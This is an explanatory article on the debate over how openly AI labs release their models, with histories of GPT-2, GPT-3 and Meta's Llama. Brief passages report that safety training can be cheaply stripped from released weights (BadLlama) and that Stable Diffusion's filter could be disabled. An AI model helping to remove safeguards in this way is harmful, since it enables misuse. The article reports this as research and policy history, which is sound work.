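# Conflicting public demands on AI labs over access to their models

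## What can an AI lab release, and who asks it to?

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers and the software that uses them to produce answers. The companies that build the most capable models are called AI labs. The best-known American labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI, and the leading Chinese labs include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Each lab decides how much access to give outsiders to each model. It may offer a chat window, for example, or a file that anyone can download and alter.

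AI labs draw complaints whether they release their models or withhold them. In September 2023 protesters accused Meta of "irreversible proliferation" because it had put its models up for download. The following February Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company, accusing it of breaking a promise to put the public before profit and demanding that it return to its open-source roots. *Untangling AI Openness*, a 2026 law-review article by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, cites both cases and argues that "open or closed?" is the wrong question, because a lab can open one part of a model and close another.

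Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service that the developer or a partner runs. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, though the lab may withhold everything else. A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, code and documentation. Labs and journalists often call open-weight models "open source", but the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, defines that term more strictly for AI.

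### The parts of a model

Weights matter most because whoever holds them can run and alter the model without asking anyone, but running them takes money. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) prices the hardware for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the model fills 810 gigabytes of memory. One Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres, holds 80 gigabytes and cost about $25,000 in early 2025, so loading the model takes eleven chips. Working through a very long text needs another 123 gigabytes and a twelfth chip, raising the total to $300,000 before servers and electricity. Storing each weight in one byte cuts the minimum to eight chips and $200,000. Small models don't need this hardware, and an 8-billion-weight version of DeepSeek's R1 runs on a personal computer.

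Anyone who holds the weights can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A health company can do this to build a diagnostic tool, but others can do it to remove the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) adds that people also weaken safeguards by accident, because small, innocent-looking changes can make a model less likely to refuse, and standard tests often miss the damage. The lab cannot repair any of this afterwards, because it can delete the weights from its own site but not from other people's disks. A licence that forbids certain uses is also hard to enforce once strangers hold copies.

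A lab can release two kinds of code. Inference code runs a finished model, and labs that publish weights normally publish it too. Training code shows how the lab produced the weights, so scientists who have it can check the method and, with the data and enough chips, try to repeat it. Like weights, code can't be recalled once published, but on its own it gives people much less to misuse.

Training data shows what a model could have learned, and from whom. Nobel and colleagues point to an investigation that found thousands of pictures of child sexual abuse in a popular open collection of images. Outsiders could not have discovered this in a company's private collection. Once copies of a dataset circulate, the lab cannot withdraw them. But a lab can give partial access to data in ways it cannot with weights. Solaiman and colleagues list search tools, published statistics, replies to privacy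 requests and disclosure to a court, and a lab can close a search tool at any time.

Documentation ranges from system cards, in which developers report a model's tests, risks and safeguards, to logs of what the model does in daily use. It lets outsiders judge a model they cannot inspect directly. Some labs also publish their system prompts, the instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. Their wording can greatly affect what the chatbot says. In July 2025 xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims so long as it could back them up, and within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". A lab cannot withdraw a published document once people have saved it. Hardly any lab offers a feed of logs, but one that did could cut it off.

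Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. When this reasoning is visible, safety researchers can monitor it, but competitors can also use it for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. DeepSeek's licence for R1 expressly allows distillation, while OpenAI stated in its documentation in 2025 that it does not show its models' raw reasoning. A lab can hide the reasoning at any time but cannot take back what people have already collected. Distillation also works with ordinary answers, so anyone who collects enough of a closed model's output can copy some of its ability.

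A lab that offers its model as a service, through a chat page or an application programming interface (API, a connection for other people's software), keeps control of the model and can monitor requests, limit them, block a user or switch the model off. The drawback for customers is that the lab can change the model without notice and see whatever they send. Some labs also sell fine-tuning through the API, and Solaiman and colleagues point out that this can undo safeguards in a closed model too.

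Labs can give chosen researchers more than they give the public, such as an early version of a model or, in principle, its weights, which much research on a model's internal workings requires. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports more than a hundred outside testers who between them spoke 45 languages. Vetted access, which is limited to people or organisations that the developer or a government has approved, works the same way. The lab can end such an arrangement unless a file has already leaked. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) records that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and that the weights leaked twelve days later.

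### From one scale to many

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wrote that paper to replace "open versus closed" with a scale of six levels. Only the developer has access to a fully closed system, as with DeepMind's language model Gopher. In a staged release, the developer makes a system available in steps while watching for harm, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Hosted access lets people use a system through a simple interface while it runs on the developer's machines. API access, which is how OpenAI first released GPT-3, allows more varied use. A downloadable system includes the weights but not all the other components. A fully open system includes every component, as with the language model BLOOM, which over a thousand researchers built in public.

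The more open a release is, the more outsiders can audit and study the model, and the less the developer can control it. Solaiman describes this as a tension between concentrating power and mitigating risk. Among language models announced from 2018 to 2022, those with fewer than six billion weights were mostly near the open end of the scale, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. Staged release fits awkwardly on the scale because it is a timetable rather than a degree of openness. GPT-2, which was released in stages, had moved to "downloadable" by 2023.

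A position on the scale also doesn't show whether people can use what the lab offers. *Beyond Release* separates release, which is whether the lab has made a part available, from access, which is whether a given person can do anything with it. Access depends on resourcing, meaning hardware and money; on technical usability, meaning interfaces and the skill they demand; and on utility, such as whether the model works well in the user's language. The $300,000 Llama model is available to everyone, but most people can't afford to use it, while a closed chatbot with a free web page is usable by most people even though its weights are not public. Access also affects the risk of harm, since an easy interface helps an unskilled wrongdoer whether or not the weights are public. The paper's authors come from Hugging Face and the Center for AI Safety, among other places, so the distinction has support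 from people who often disagree about openness, although the paper notes that not every author endorses every part of it.

Nobel and colleagues go further and replace the single scale with "differential openness", which splits an AI system into eight components: computing hardware, data, source code, weights, system prompts, operational controls and records, the application that people use, and the human workforce. Each component has its own range from closed to open, and a closed component can cancel the benefit of an open one. For example, published weights are of little use to a start-up that cannot rent the chips to run them.

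In their survey of ten leading models, six had public weights. Nvidia released the training code and part of the training data for one of the six, Nemotron-4. The labs behind the other five kept both private. None of the ten models came with running logs, so none was fully open. A lab that announces an "open" model has usually published the weights, the code to run them and some documents.

### Who asks for what

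The evidence for some of the demands below is a lawsuit, a bill or a protest, and for others it is researchers' published arguments.

| Part | Who asks for release, and why | Who asks for restriction, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Open-source developers, to build without paying per use; scientists, to study a model's workings; Musk, in the suit against OpenAI; the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan, to support open models | Safety campaigners, because nobody can recall weights and users can strip safeguards; supporters of California's SB 1047, to impose safety duties that last after release; Senator Josh Hawley, to cut AI trade with China |
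| Code | Scientists, to repeat and check results; developers, to reuse it | Labs, to protect their lead and their intellectual property and to limit misuse |
| Training data | Scientists and auditors, to find bias and illegal material | Authors, artists and people whose private records it contains, because publication spreads their material further; labs, citing competition |
| Documentation and logs | Researchers and officials, to judge risks and trace failures | Security defenders, because attackers can study known weaknesses; privacy advocates, because logs hold personal data |
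| Visible reasoning | Safety researchers, to monitor a model; developers, to train other models on it | Labs, to protect their lead and limit misuse |
| Use through a service | Businesses and the public, who lack the hardware or skill to run a model | Officials and labs, to keep out minors and users in barred regions |
| Deeper research access | Independent researchers and auditors, to test a lab's claims | Labs, to protect trade secrets, personal data and security |

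Several of these groups are divided, most clearly officials. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which included duties that, according to Nobel and colleagues, no developer of a leading open-weight model could have met. The governor vetoed it, and a year later the White House called for government support of open models. Security defenders are also divided. Programmers have long held that many readers find a bug faster than a few, which favours openness, but the messaging service Signal keeps its spam filter private because spammers would read the code and adapt.

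Rival companies have a commercial interest in how open AI models are. Musk's xAI published the weights of Grok-1 less than three weeks after he sued OpenAI, but kept those of the later Grok 4.1 private. Nobel and colleagues also see a commercial motive in Meta's free models, because they undercut competitors that charge for access.

Two demands contradict each other when they concern the same part and the same audience. Public weights are the clearest example. Open-source developers want anyone to be able to download them, while some safety campaigners want nobody to, and no lab can satisfy both with the same model. A staged release postpones the decision to publish or withhold the weights. An estimate of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible, may inform that decision. Full copies of training data raise a similar conflict between a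 researcher who wants to search the whole collection and a novelist who wants no more copies of their novel in circulation.

Other demands only appear to conflict. A critic can consistently ask a lab to publish its training data and withhold its weights, because the data would let the public examine what went into the model without being able to run it. An author may want to know whether a lab used a particular book without wanting the lab to post the book online, and a search tool would let the author check. Auditors want to inspect safety filters, while security defenders want to keep attackers from studying them, and a lab can serve both by giving access only to chosen researchers. The same arrangement could let safety researchers read a model's reasoning without revealing it to competitors. However, it lets the lab pick its own examiners, and many advocates of openness object to labs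 having that kind of control.

### Openness in the research literature

Of the two academic fields that study the harms of AI, AI safety concentrates on the dangers of capable systems, and AI ethics concentrates on injustice and harm to people now. One might expect safety researchers to favour closed models and ethics researchers to favour open ones. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) offers some evidence on this. The study gathered about 3,550 papers up to July 2025, half from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from safety research. A language model scored each paper on how directly it engages with the tensions between the fields and how far it integrates their concerns.

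The scores sort papers into four groups. "Disengagement" papers neither engage with the other side's concerns nor integrate them. "Compartmentalized coexistence" papers include both sets of concerns but don't address the disagreements between them. "Radical confrontation" papers address the disagreements mainly to reject the other side, and "critical bridging" papers both engage and integrate. The two authors checked 272 papers by hand. They started with a Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means chance and 1 means perfect, of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. These figures rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where those reasons persuaded them, which tends to inflate the final figure.

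Most of the AI ethics and AI safety papers (95.4%) were classed as disengaged from the other field. A second analysis used a language model to sort the contents of the remaining 163 papers into 15 themes. Openness and security was the only theme whose share differed significantly between groups of papers that treated the other field differently. No theme's share differed significantly between the two fields, so the result doesn't support the view that ethics papers favor openness and safety papers oppose it.

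The breakdown suggests this is because writers who reject the other field's outlook mostly don't discuss malicious exploitation of AI systems. The subject comes up in 24% of the coexistence papers and 15% of the bridging papers, but in none of the 32 confrontational ones. The numbers are also small, with rules for releasing research and models appearing in only about eleven of the 163 papers, and nobody independently checked how the model sorted the themes.

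According to Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, ethics papers tend to treat open weights as a matter of accountability, while safety papers treat them mainly as a matter of misuse. Some of the bridging papers add concerns about power. One argues that open weights protect users when a company changes its strategy, and another warns that openness does little for people who cannot afford to use it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see the central disagreement as how much centralised control over AI systems is justifiable, and they find that technical answers are still missing.

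## What happened when OpenAI held back GPT-2?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to release the full version. The announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), described a model with 1.5 billion weights that had learned to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt for a page or more in fairly coherent English, but on familiar topics such as Brexit only about half of its attempts were reasonable. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

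OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore published a version less than a tenth of the size, with code to run it and a technical paper, and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped that fewer of them would do so at first and that the field would use the time to discuss what to publish. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It promised to discuss it again in six months but set no date for releasing the rest.

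### Nine months of releases

In May OpenAI adopted staged release and began sharing the biggest versions early with partners in AI and security. MIT Technology Review reported this as a change of stance. OpenAI later referred to its "original staged release plan", although the February announcement did not include one.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the newly public version | What else OpenAI released |
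|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Code for generating text; a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes; a small part of the training data |
| August | 774 million | A technical report; a model legal agreement for sharing models between organisations |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text; a short document on the model's limits and biases |

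OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million and later revised the counts.

Before the May release, three months into the experiment, OpenAI considered how easily each size of the model produced coherent text, how people were using the small model, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon someone else would publish an equivalent. It concluded that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355-million-parameter version. Its decision was therefore already based partly on what other developers could do.

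### The case for releasing it

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, published one of the best-known attacks on the decision in an essay three days after the announcement. Lipton accepted that fake text was a danger. In 2015 he had trained networks that wrote bogus product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. But he was puzzled that OpenAI seemed to think it was ahead of everyone else. He argued that GPT-2 was good mainstream work and that dozens of labs could have produced something like it within a month or two, so withholding it achieved nothing. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had admitted others could build such a model and only wanted to buy a little time. Lipton replied that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to start a serious discussion.

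Anima Anandkumar, another machine-learning researcher, made the charge of publicity-seeking more bluntly, accusing OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reported that so many alarming stories appeared on the same day because the lab had briefed selected journalists under an embargo, though the article also called embargoes normal practice. The briefing shows that OpenAI planned the coverage, but not that its worry was insincere, and Lipton himself thought the lab might be both worried and seeking attention. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell called a "too dangerous to release" headline overwrought but described the model's text as astoundingly humanlike.

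Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, made the more general argument that publicity is a better defence than secrecy against deceptive technologies. In his account, destructive technologies such as nuclear weapons do physical harm, and only tight control of materials and knowledge protects people from them. Deceptive technologies work by fooling people, so they lose most of their power once the public knows what they can do. Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few viewers knew it was possible. Photoshop later gave the same ability to anyone with a computer, but society coped well because everyone had heard of Photoshop. Zhang expected society to adapt to fake text in the same way.

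Zhang also doubted that GPT-2 was good enough to misuse. In OpenAI's showcase example, a story about English-speaking unicorns, the animals have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. He originally added that the model's unselected output was even worse, but withdrew this after learning that he had linked to the wrong samples. The correct samples were much closer to the hand-picked ones, which weakened this part of his argument.

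Zhang's complaint about science applied however good the model was. He argued that researchers need code and weights to check a striking result and build on it, and that people trusted OpenAI's claims only because it had released so much earlier work. He knew of no AI lab that had previously refused to release its work in the name of safety, and he feared that others would copy OpenAI. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date.

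### The case for holding it back

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied to Zhang in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He was mainly worried about astroturfing, or faking public support. During the American dispute over net neutrality, somebody flooded the communications regulator with fake comments, which investigators could spot because they followed almost the same template. A model like GPT-2 could write each comment differently at almost no cost.

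Zelikman thought the comparison with Photoshop failed because people mostly use pictures to reinforce what they say in words. If readers stopped trusting text, he thought, they would lose either anonymity, because websites would verify every user, or open forums, because people would listen only to those they already trusted. He also rejected the claim that GPT-2 was nothing new. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a word from a long passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts real text. The previous best was 99, and people score about 1 to 2.

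Zelikman agreed with the critics on the practical point. He expected a copy online within months and accepted that the governments and large companies with the most to gain from the model could build their own. He defended OpenAI's choice mainly as practice on a model whose release would do limited harm. Lowe (2019) made a similar point in *OpenAI's GPT-2*, asking whether researchers should wait until their work did serious damage before deciding how to handle such cases.

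Much of the quarrel was therefore about precedent. Zhang and Zelikman both expected other labs to learn from OpenAI's example, but they disagreed about whether the lesson was a good one. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching and research group fast.ai, made a case for release but left open whether OpenAI should have released the model, because judging misuse takes people from several fields.

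In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) tried to explain the disagreement over GPT-2 without taking a side. They traced most disputes to three kinds of belief: how bad misuse would be compared with a concentration of power in a few labs, whether restriction works when others can build the same thing, and whether much more dangerous systems are coming soon. Lipton's main objection concerns the second and Zelikman's defence the third, so both could be right.

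The two authors also noted that AI researchers had never published everything. Few released a system that others could run straight away, and the reasons were often practical or commercial. They wanted established procedures for deciding what to withhold, as in biology and computer security, partly so that labs could not cite the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping their advances to themselves. Their earlier paper, *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019), added that caution need not threaten every kind of openness, because a release can be limited in several ways.

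### What OpenAI measured between stages

OpenAI let four universities study the unreleased versions and included their early results in its August technical report. Irene Solaiman, who later devised the six-level scale of openness, was the report's lead author.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In one group, 72% judged them credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. According to a footnote in OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, a person generated the samples and chose some of them to imitate how a disinformation team would work, so the 72% reflects human selection as well as the model's writing.

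A later Cornell survey rated the credibility of each version's output on a ten-point scale. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* gives the scores as 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the full model. The small increase at the last step made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. This argument from marginal risk has a weakness when a lab releases a model in stages, because the lab is comparing each version with one it has already published. OpenAI had released the 774-million version only three months earlier. If the steps are small enough, a lab could find each one nearly harmless even if the whole series is not.

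OpenAI trained a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text in the laboratory, but said that a working system would probably need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. People write most of the text online, so even a low error rate would flag many human posts. If a website screened a million posts, 10,000 of them machine-written, a detector that was wrong 5% of the time on both kinds would catch 9,500 machine-written posts and also flag 49,500 human ones. About five out of six flagged posts would be human-written. Text from larger models was also harder to detect, and fine-tuning lowered accuracy further.

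Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism, showing that extremists could do the same. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of anyone misusing the model, though it admitted that it could not know about every threat. It had come across some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code, instructions or actual cases.

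None of this could show whether the delay had prevented harm. The surveys measured what readers found credible, not whether they would change a vote or share the story. For most of 2019 the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of known misuse was weak evidence about the full one. Nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. OpenAI's stages lasted about three months each, and Solaiman wrote in 2023 that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

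OpenAI also chose who could study the larger versions. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, warned that testers chosen this way may seem to risk losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the testers instead.

### The people who rebuilt it

By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size copy. Some organisations had followed its example. Hugging Face decided not to release a large GPT-2 model. The University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built a similar model called Grover and at first kept its larger versions private. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a small version of its own text generator. Meanwhile the chipmaker Nvidia trained a GPT-2 model with 8.3 billion weights, more than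 five times as many as OpenAI's.

Connor Leahy, a student in Germany, nearly released his own replication of GPT-2. His *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes training it for about a week on a cluster of Google chips more powerful than the hardware OpenAI had used. In June he announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone gave him a good reason not to. An hour's conversation with OpenAI staff did not change his mind, but a later talk with Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, persuaded him not to publish.

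By then Leahy had also learned, after comparing the two models with OpenAI's help, that his copy was poor. His *Addendum* gives its perplexity on LAMBADA as 109, against GPT-2's 8.6. He suspected that it wrote worse text than the smallest version OpenAI had already published. He still thought somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model, but he kept it private mainly because releasing it would undermine his message. He called the decision mostly symbolic. He wrote that somebody would eventually succeed in building a copy, and that researchers should be in the habit of cooperating before then. His decision is better evidence that people could persuade a determined outsider than that OpenAI's policy kept a dangerous model off the internet.

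Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, replicated GPT-2 soon after OpenAI's August release. They had never worked on language models before. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they and their colleagues adapted Grover's code and collected web pages by following popular Reddit links, as OpenAI had done. Training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices, and Google provided the computing. On most tests their model had a perplexity similar to GPT-2's. They published the weights, arguing that many others could replicate the model too and that large language models were the best tools for detecting machine-written text.

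When OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, a close copy was already public. OpenAI said it was going ahead to give other developers an example of a complete staged release, and acknowledged that others had published larger models since August. The students' dataset outlasted their model. People were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month in April 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

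### GPT-3 as a paid service

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, to itself and in June 2020 began offering access through an API to customers it had approved. The model had 175 billion weights, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI gave three reasons for using an API: fees would pay for research, few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and OpenAI could cut off anyone who misused the service. Only the last had also been a reason for holding back GPT-2 in 2019. An early tester's post, *This is the OpenAI API. It makes spookily good twitter bots*, showed how easily the service could play a character in conversation. OpenAI had worried that people would use GPT-2 for impersonation, and the API let it monitor for this while selling access.

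In 2022 Toby Shevlane, then a researcher at the University of Oxford, named this arrangement "structured access" and made a general case for it. Earlier debates had treated a model as information, which a lab either publishes or keeps secret. Shevlane argued that a model is also a tool, which people can use remotely without owning it. To make this safe, a developer has to limit what users can do with the model and stop them from altering or copying it to get round the limits. Both are easier when the model runs on the developer's machines.

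Structured access does not give the critics of 2019 the weights they asked for. The model's owner also decides who may use it and for what, which is the concentration of power that Whittlestone and Ovadya warned about.

That complaint grew louder in September 2020, when Microsoft, which had invested a billion dollars in OpenAI the year before, announced an exclusive licence to GPT-3. Other customers could still use the API, but only Microsoft could build the underlying model into its own products. Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that this seemed the opposite of open. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI* notes that OpenAI's 2018 charter promised to avoid work that would "unduly concentrate power", and reports that members of the AI community objected to OpenAI becoming more closed after the Microsoft deal. Safety could explain why OpenAI kept the weights off the internet, and perhaps why it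 preferred one licensee to many, but the need for money and computing power, not safety, explains why that licensee was its largest investor.

Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy* dates the founding of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group that set out to build an open version of GPT-3, to July 2020. That was after OpenAI had launched the service but two months before Microsoft announced its licence, so the dates don't fit the link sometimes made between the licence and the founding. The founders were Sid Black, Leo Gao and Leahy, who a year earlier had withheld a copy of GPT-2 for the sake of a norm. By 2021 Leahy was arguing that safety researchers outside the big companies needed large models to study. EleutherAI assembled its own training dataset, The Pile, and from 2021 published the weights of several models. The largest of the early models had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3.

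### How people have judged the decision since

Jack Clark, who had publicly defended the decision as OpenAI's policy director, looked back on it in 2024, when he was at Anthropic. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his view that one can be right about what will happen and still be wrong about when. Clark thought this was a serious problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy now, and warned that governments rarely give back powers they have acquired. He still supported the 2019 recommendation that governments should monitor AI's progress and effects more systematically. Willison noted that training a GPT-2-class model from scratch by then cost about $20, compared with the $50,000 it had cost at Brown.

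The falling price supports Lipton on one point, since no lab could have kept this level of ability scarce for long. It is weaker evidence on whether the nine-month delay was worthwhile. During the delay, outside teams tested the larger versions before the public had them, and several labs thought about misuse before publishing. OpenAI could have arranged the tests without an alarming announcement, but the other labs might not have paid attention without one.

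Sceptics still bring up GPT-2 when a lab warns about its own product, as some did over Anthropic's Claude Mythos in 2026. *Be skeptical of OpenAI's rogue hacker agent story*, by the computer scientist John Thickstun, appeared that July. It begins with the February 2019 announcement and argues that when OpenAI calls AI dangerous, investors hear that it is powerful. Labs do have this incentive to issue warnings, but it exists whether or not a particular warning is true, so each warning needs its own evidence. OpenAI had published GPT-2's size, a technical paper and samples that critics could examine. In 2023 it withheld even the number of weights in GPT-4, citing competition as well as safety.

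## Why was Meta criticised both for opening its models and for closing them?

While OpenAI was turning its models into paid services, some other companies gave theirs away. Stability AI, a London start-up, published the weights of its image generator Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, presented this as a way to make the technology available to everyone instead of leaving it to a few large firms. The company also sold image generation through its own website, and in October it raised about $100 million from investors.

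The model came with a filter for sexual images, which users could turn off by editing a few lines of code. On 20 September Anna Eshoo, a Democrat who represented part of Silicon Valley in Congress, complained to the national security adviser and the White House science office. She wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornography, some of it showing real people, and pictures of badly beaten Asian women. She asked officials to use any powers they had, including export controls, against the release of unsafe models. Such controls could at best have slowed later releases. OpenAI offered its own image generator, DALL-E 2, only as a service.

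Meta soon faced the same complaint from Congress. It has since opened, closed and partly reopened its models, and developers who had built on them have criticised it for closing them.

### Galactica and the LLaMA leak

Meta first reversed a decision on access in November 2022. On 15 November it released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million scientific papers, textbooks and similar texts, and put a free demonstration online. Meta wanted scientists to use it to summarise research and draft articles. Visitors quickly got it to write an encyclopaedia entry about bears in space and to cite nonexistent papers, sometimes attributing them to real researchers. Meta closed the demonstration on 17 November. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it".

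Meta removed Galactica's public demo but left the weights online for researchers. A determined spammer could still run the model unsupervised, so embarrassment probably explains the decision better than fear of misuse. Meta had little money at stake, since Galactica's licence barred commercial use. ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched about two weeks later, also made up facts and references, but OpenAI kept it running.

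Meta tried vetted access next. On 24 February 2023 it announced LLaMA, a set of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. As TIME reported that August, Meta at first approved researchers case by case, and a week later the weights leaked online. Meta had said that its checks would prevent misuse, but they depended on every approved person keeping the weights private. Meta asked websites to take down copies, but kept approving researchers and defended its approach as a balance between openness and responsibility.

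Hobbyists soon had the smallest LLaMA running on laptops, and researchers at Stanford University fine-tuned it to follow instructions for less than $600. In June Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on a Senate technology subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They complained, in a letter quoted by TIME, that Meta seemed to have given no thought to the ethics of what they called its "public release". As an example, they said that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a letter from someone pretending to be the recipient's son and asking for money to get out of trouble.

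Meta had not intended a "public release", but the leak amounted to one, and the senators thought Meta should have foreseen it. Their comparison with ChatGPT was less fair, because LLaMA was a raw model that Meta had not yet trained to refuse anything. Many researchers want such a model, but the leak also gave it to strangers.

### Llama 2 and its licence

The senators asked whether Meta would change how it released models. A month later, Meta dropped the approval process, so anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2. Zuckerberg explained that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Fortune, 2023). Meta also argued that openness was safer because thousands of outsiders would find problems and help to fix them.

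Meta responded to the complaint about safeguards by training the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests and having more than 350 people try to make them misbehave before release. But that autumn, Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed this training from the 13-billion-weight chat model for less than $200. The result supports the case made by Holly Elmore, who organised a protest outside Meta's San Francisco office on 29 September 2023. She objected mainly to the publication of weights, because nobody can recall them.

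Joelle Pineau, then Meta's head of AI research, acknowledged to TIME that publishing a model gives "someone in the basement" a chance to misuse it, but said it also lets thousands of people improve it. She compared AI to computer security, where the defenders outnumber the attackers. Safety researchers doubted that the comparison held. When somebody reports a flaw in ordinary software, the maker can send every user a fix, and most users want it, but a person who has removed a model's safeguards doesn't want them back. Critics also worried about election misinformation, and GZERO Media's *Why Meta opened up* quotes one who called an open language model a "dream tool" for deceiving voters.

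Meta had commercial reasons to ignore the protesters. It earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it few sales. Outside programmers made Llama faster and cheaper to run, and Meta could use their improvements in its own products. These incentives gave Meta little reason to look for weaknesses in its safety argument, though the argument may still have been sincere.

Advocates of open source complained that Meta had not opened its models enough. The Llama 2 licence let most companies use the model for free, but any company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release had to ask Meta for permission. Only a handful of companies were that large, and most competed with Meta. The licence also forbade certain uses and barred people from using Llama's output to improve other language models. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition does not allow limits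 on who may use software or for what purpose, said Llama 2 was not open source, but Meta continued to call it open source.

Meta disclosed less about its training data as it made its weights more open. It had named the sources of LLaMA's data, including Books3, a collection of pirated books. Authors sued over Books3 shortly before Meta released Llama 2, and in its paper on the new model, Meta said only that the data came from publicly available sources.

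### The 2024 essay and the 2025 warning

Zuckerberg made his fullest case for open weights on 23 July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* (Zuckerberg, 2024) called it the first open-source model at the frontier, meaning about as capable as the best closed ones. He compared AI to operating systems. Companies once sold their own closed versions of Unix, but the free system Linux overtook them because so many programmers worked on it, and he expected Llama to overtake closed models in the same way.

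Mark Zuckerberg thought open models would cause fewer accidents because more people could examine them. He also thought that if everybody had similar models, governments and big companies could use their far greater computing power to hold back small groups that meant harm. This is plausible for spam or hacking, where defenders can use the same tools at larger scale. It is weaker for a biological weapon, because a defender with a thousand times as many chips may still have no vaccine.

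Zuckerberg also rejected the argument that American labs should stay closed to keep their models from China. He wrote that a model fits on a small drive and that China's spies would steal it anyway, so closing models would mostly hurt universities and small firms. That November, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built an intelligence tool on an old Llama model. Meta's licence banned military use but had not prevented the project, which Meta said was unauthorised. However, a single outdated model may not have added much to what China could build itself.

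The essay gave business reasons for releasing Llama openly. TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'* quotes Zuckerberg's wish to avoid "locking into a competitor's closed ecosystem". Meta reaches most of its users through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, and Zuckerberg resented Apple's rules and fees. He did not want to depend on another company's AI as well. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama would not cut its revenue. TIME noted that the strategy had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure.

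These reasons would hold only while Meta was not trying to sell its models. Zuckerberg had also said that safety could change the policy, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop publishing weights if a model's abilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible.

A year after the essay, Zuckerberg was more cautious. In a letter of 30 July 2025 on "personal superintelligence", by which he meant AI that is more capable than people and works for each individual, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns. *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful about what we choose to open-source'* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted the letter with his earlier enthusiasm for open models. The letter did not say which abilities would make a model too dangerous to publish, so outsiders could not tell whether Meta was applying a safety rule or leaving itself free to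 decide later.

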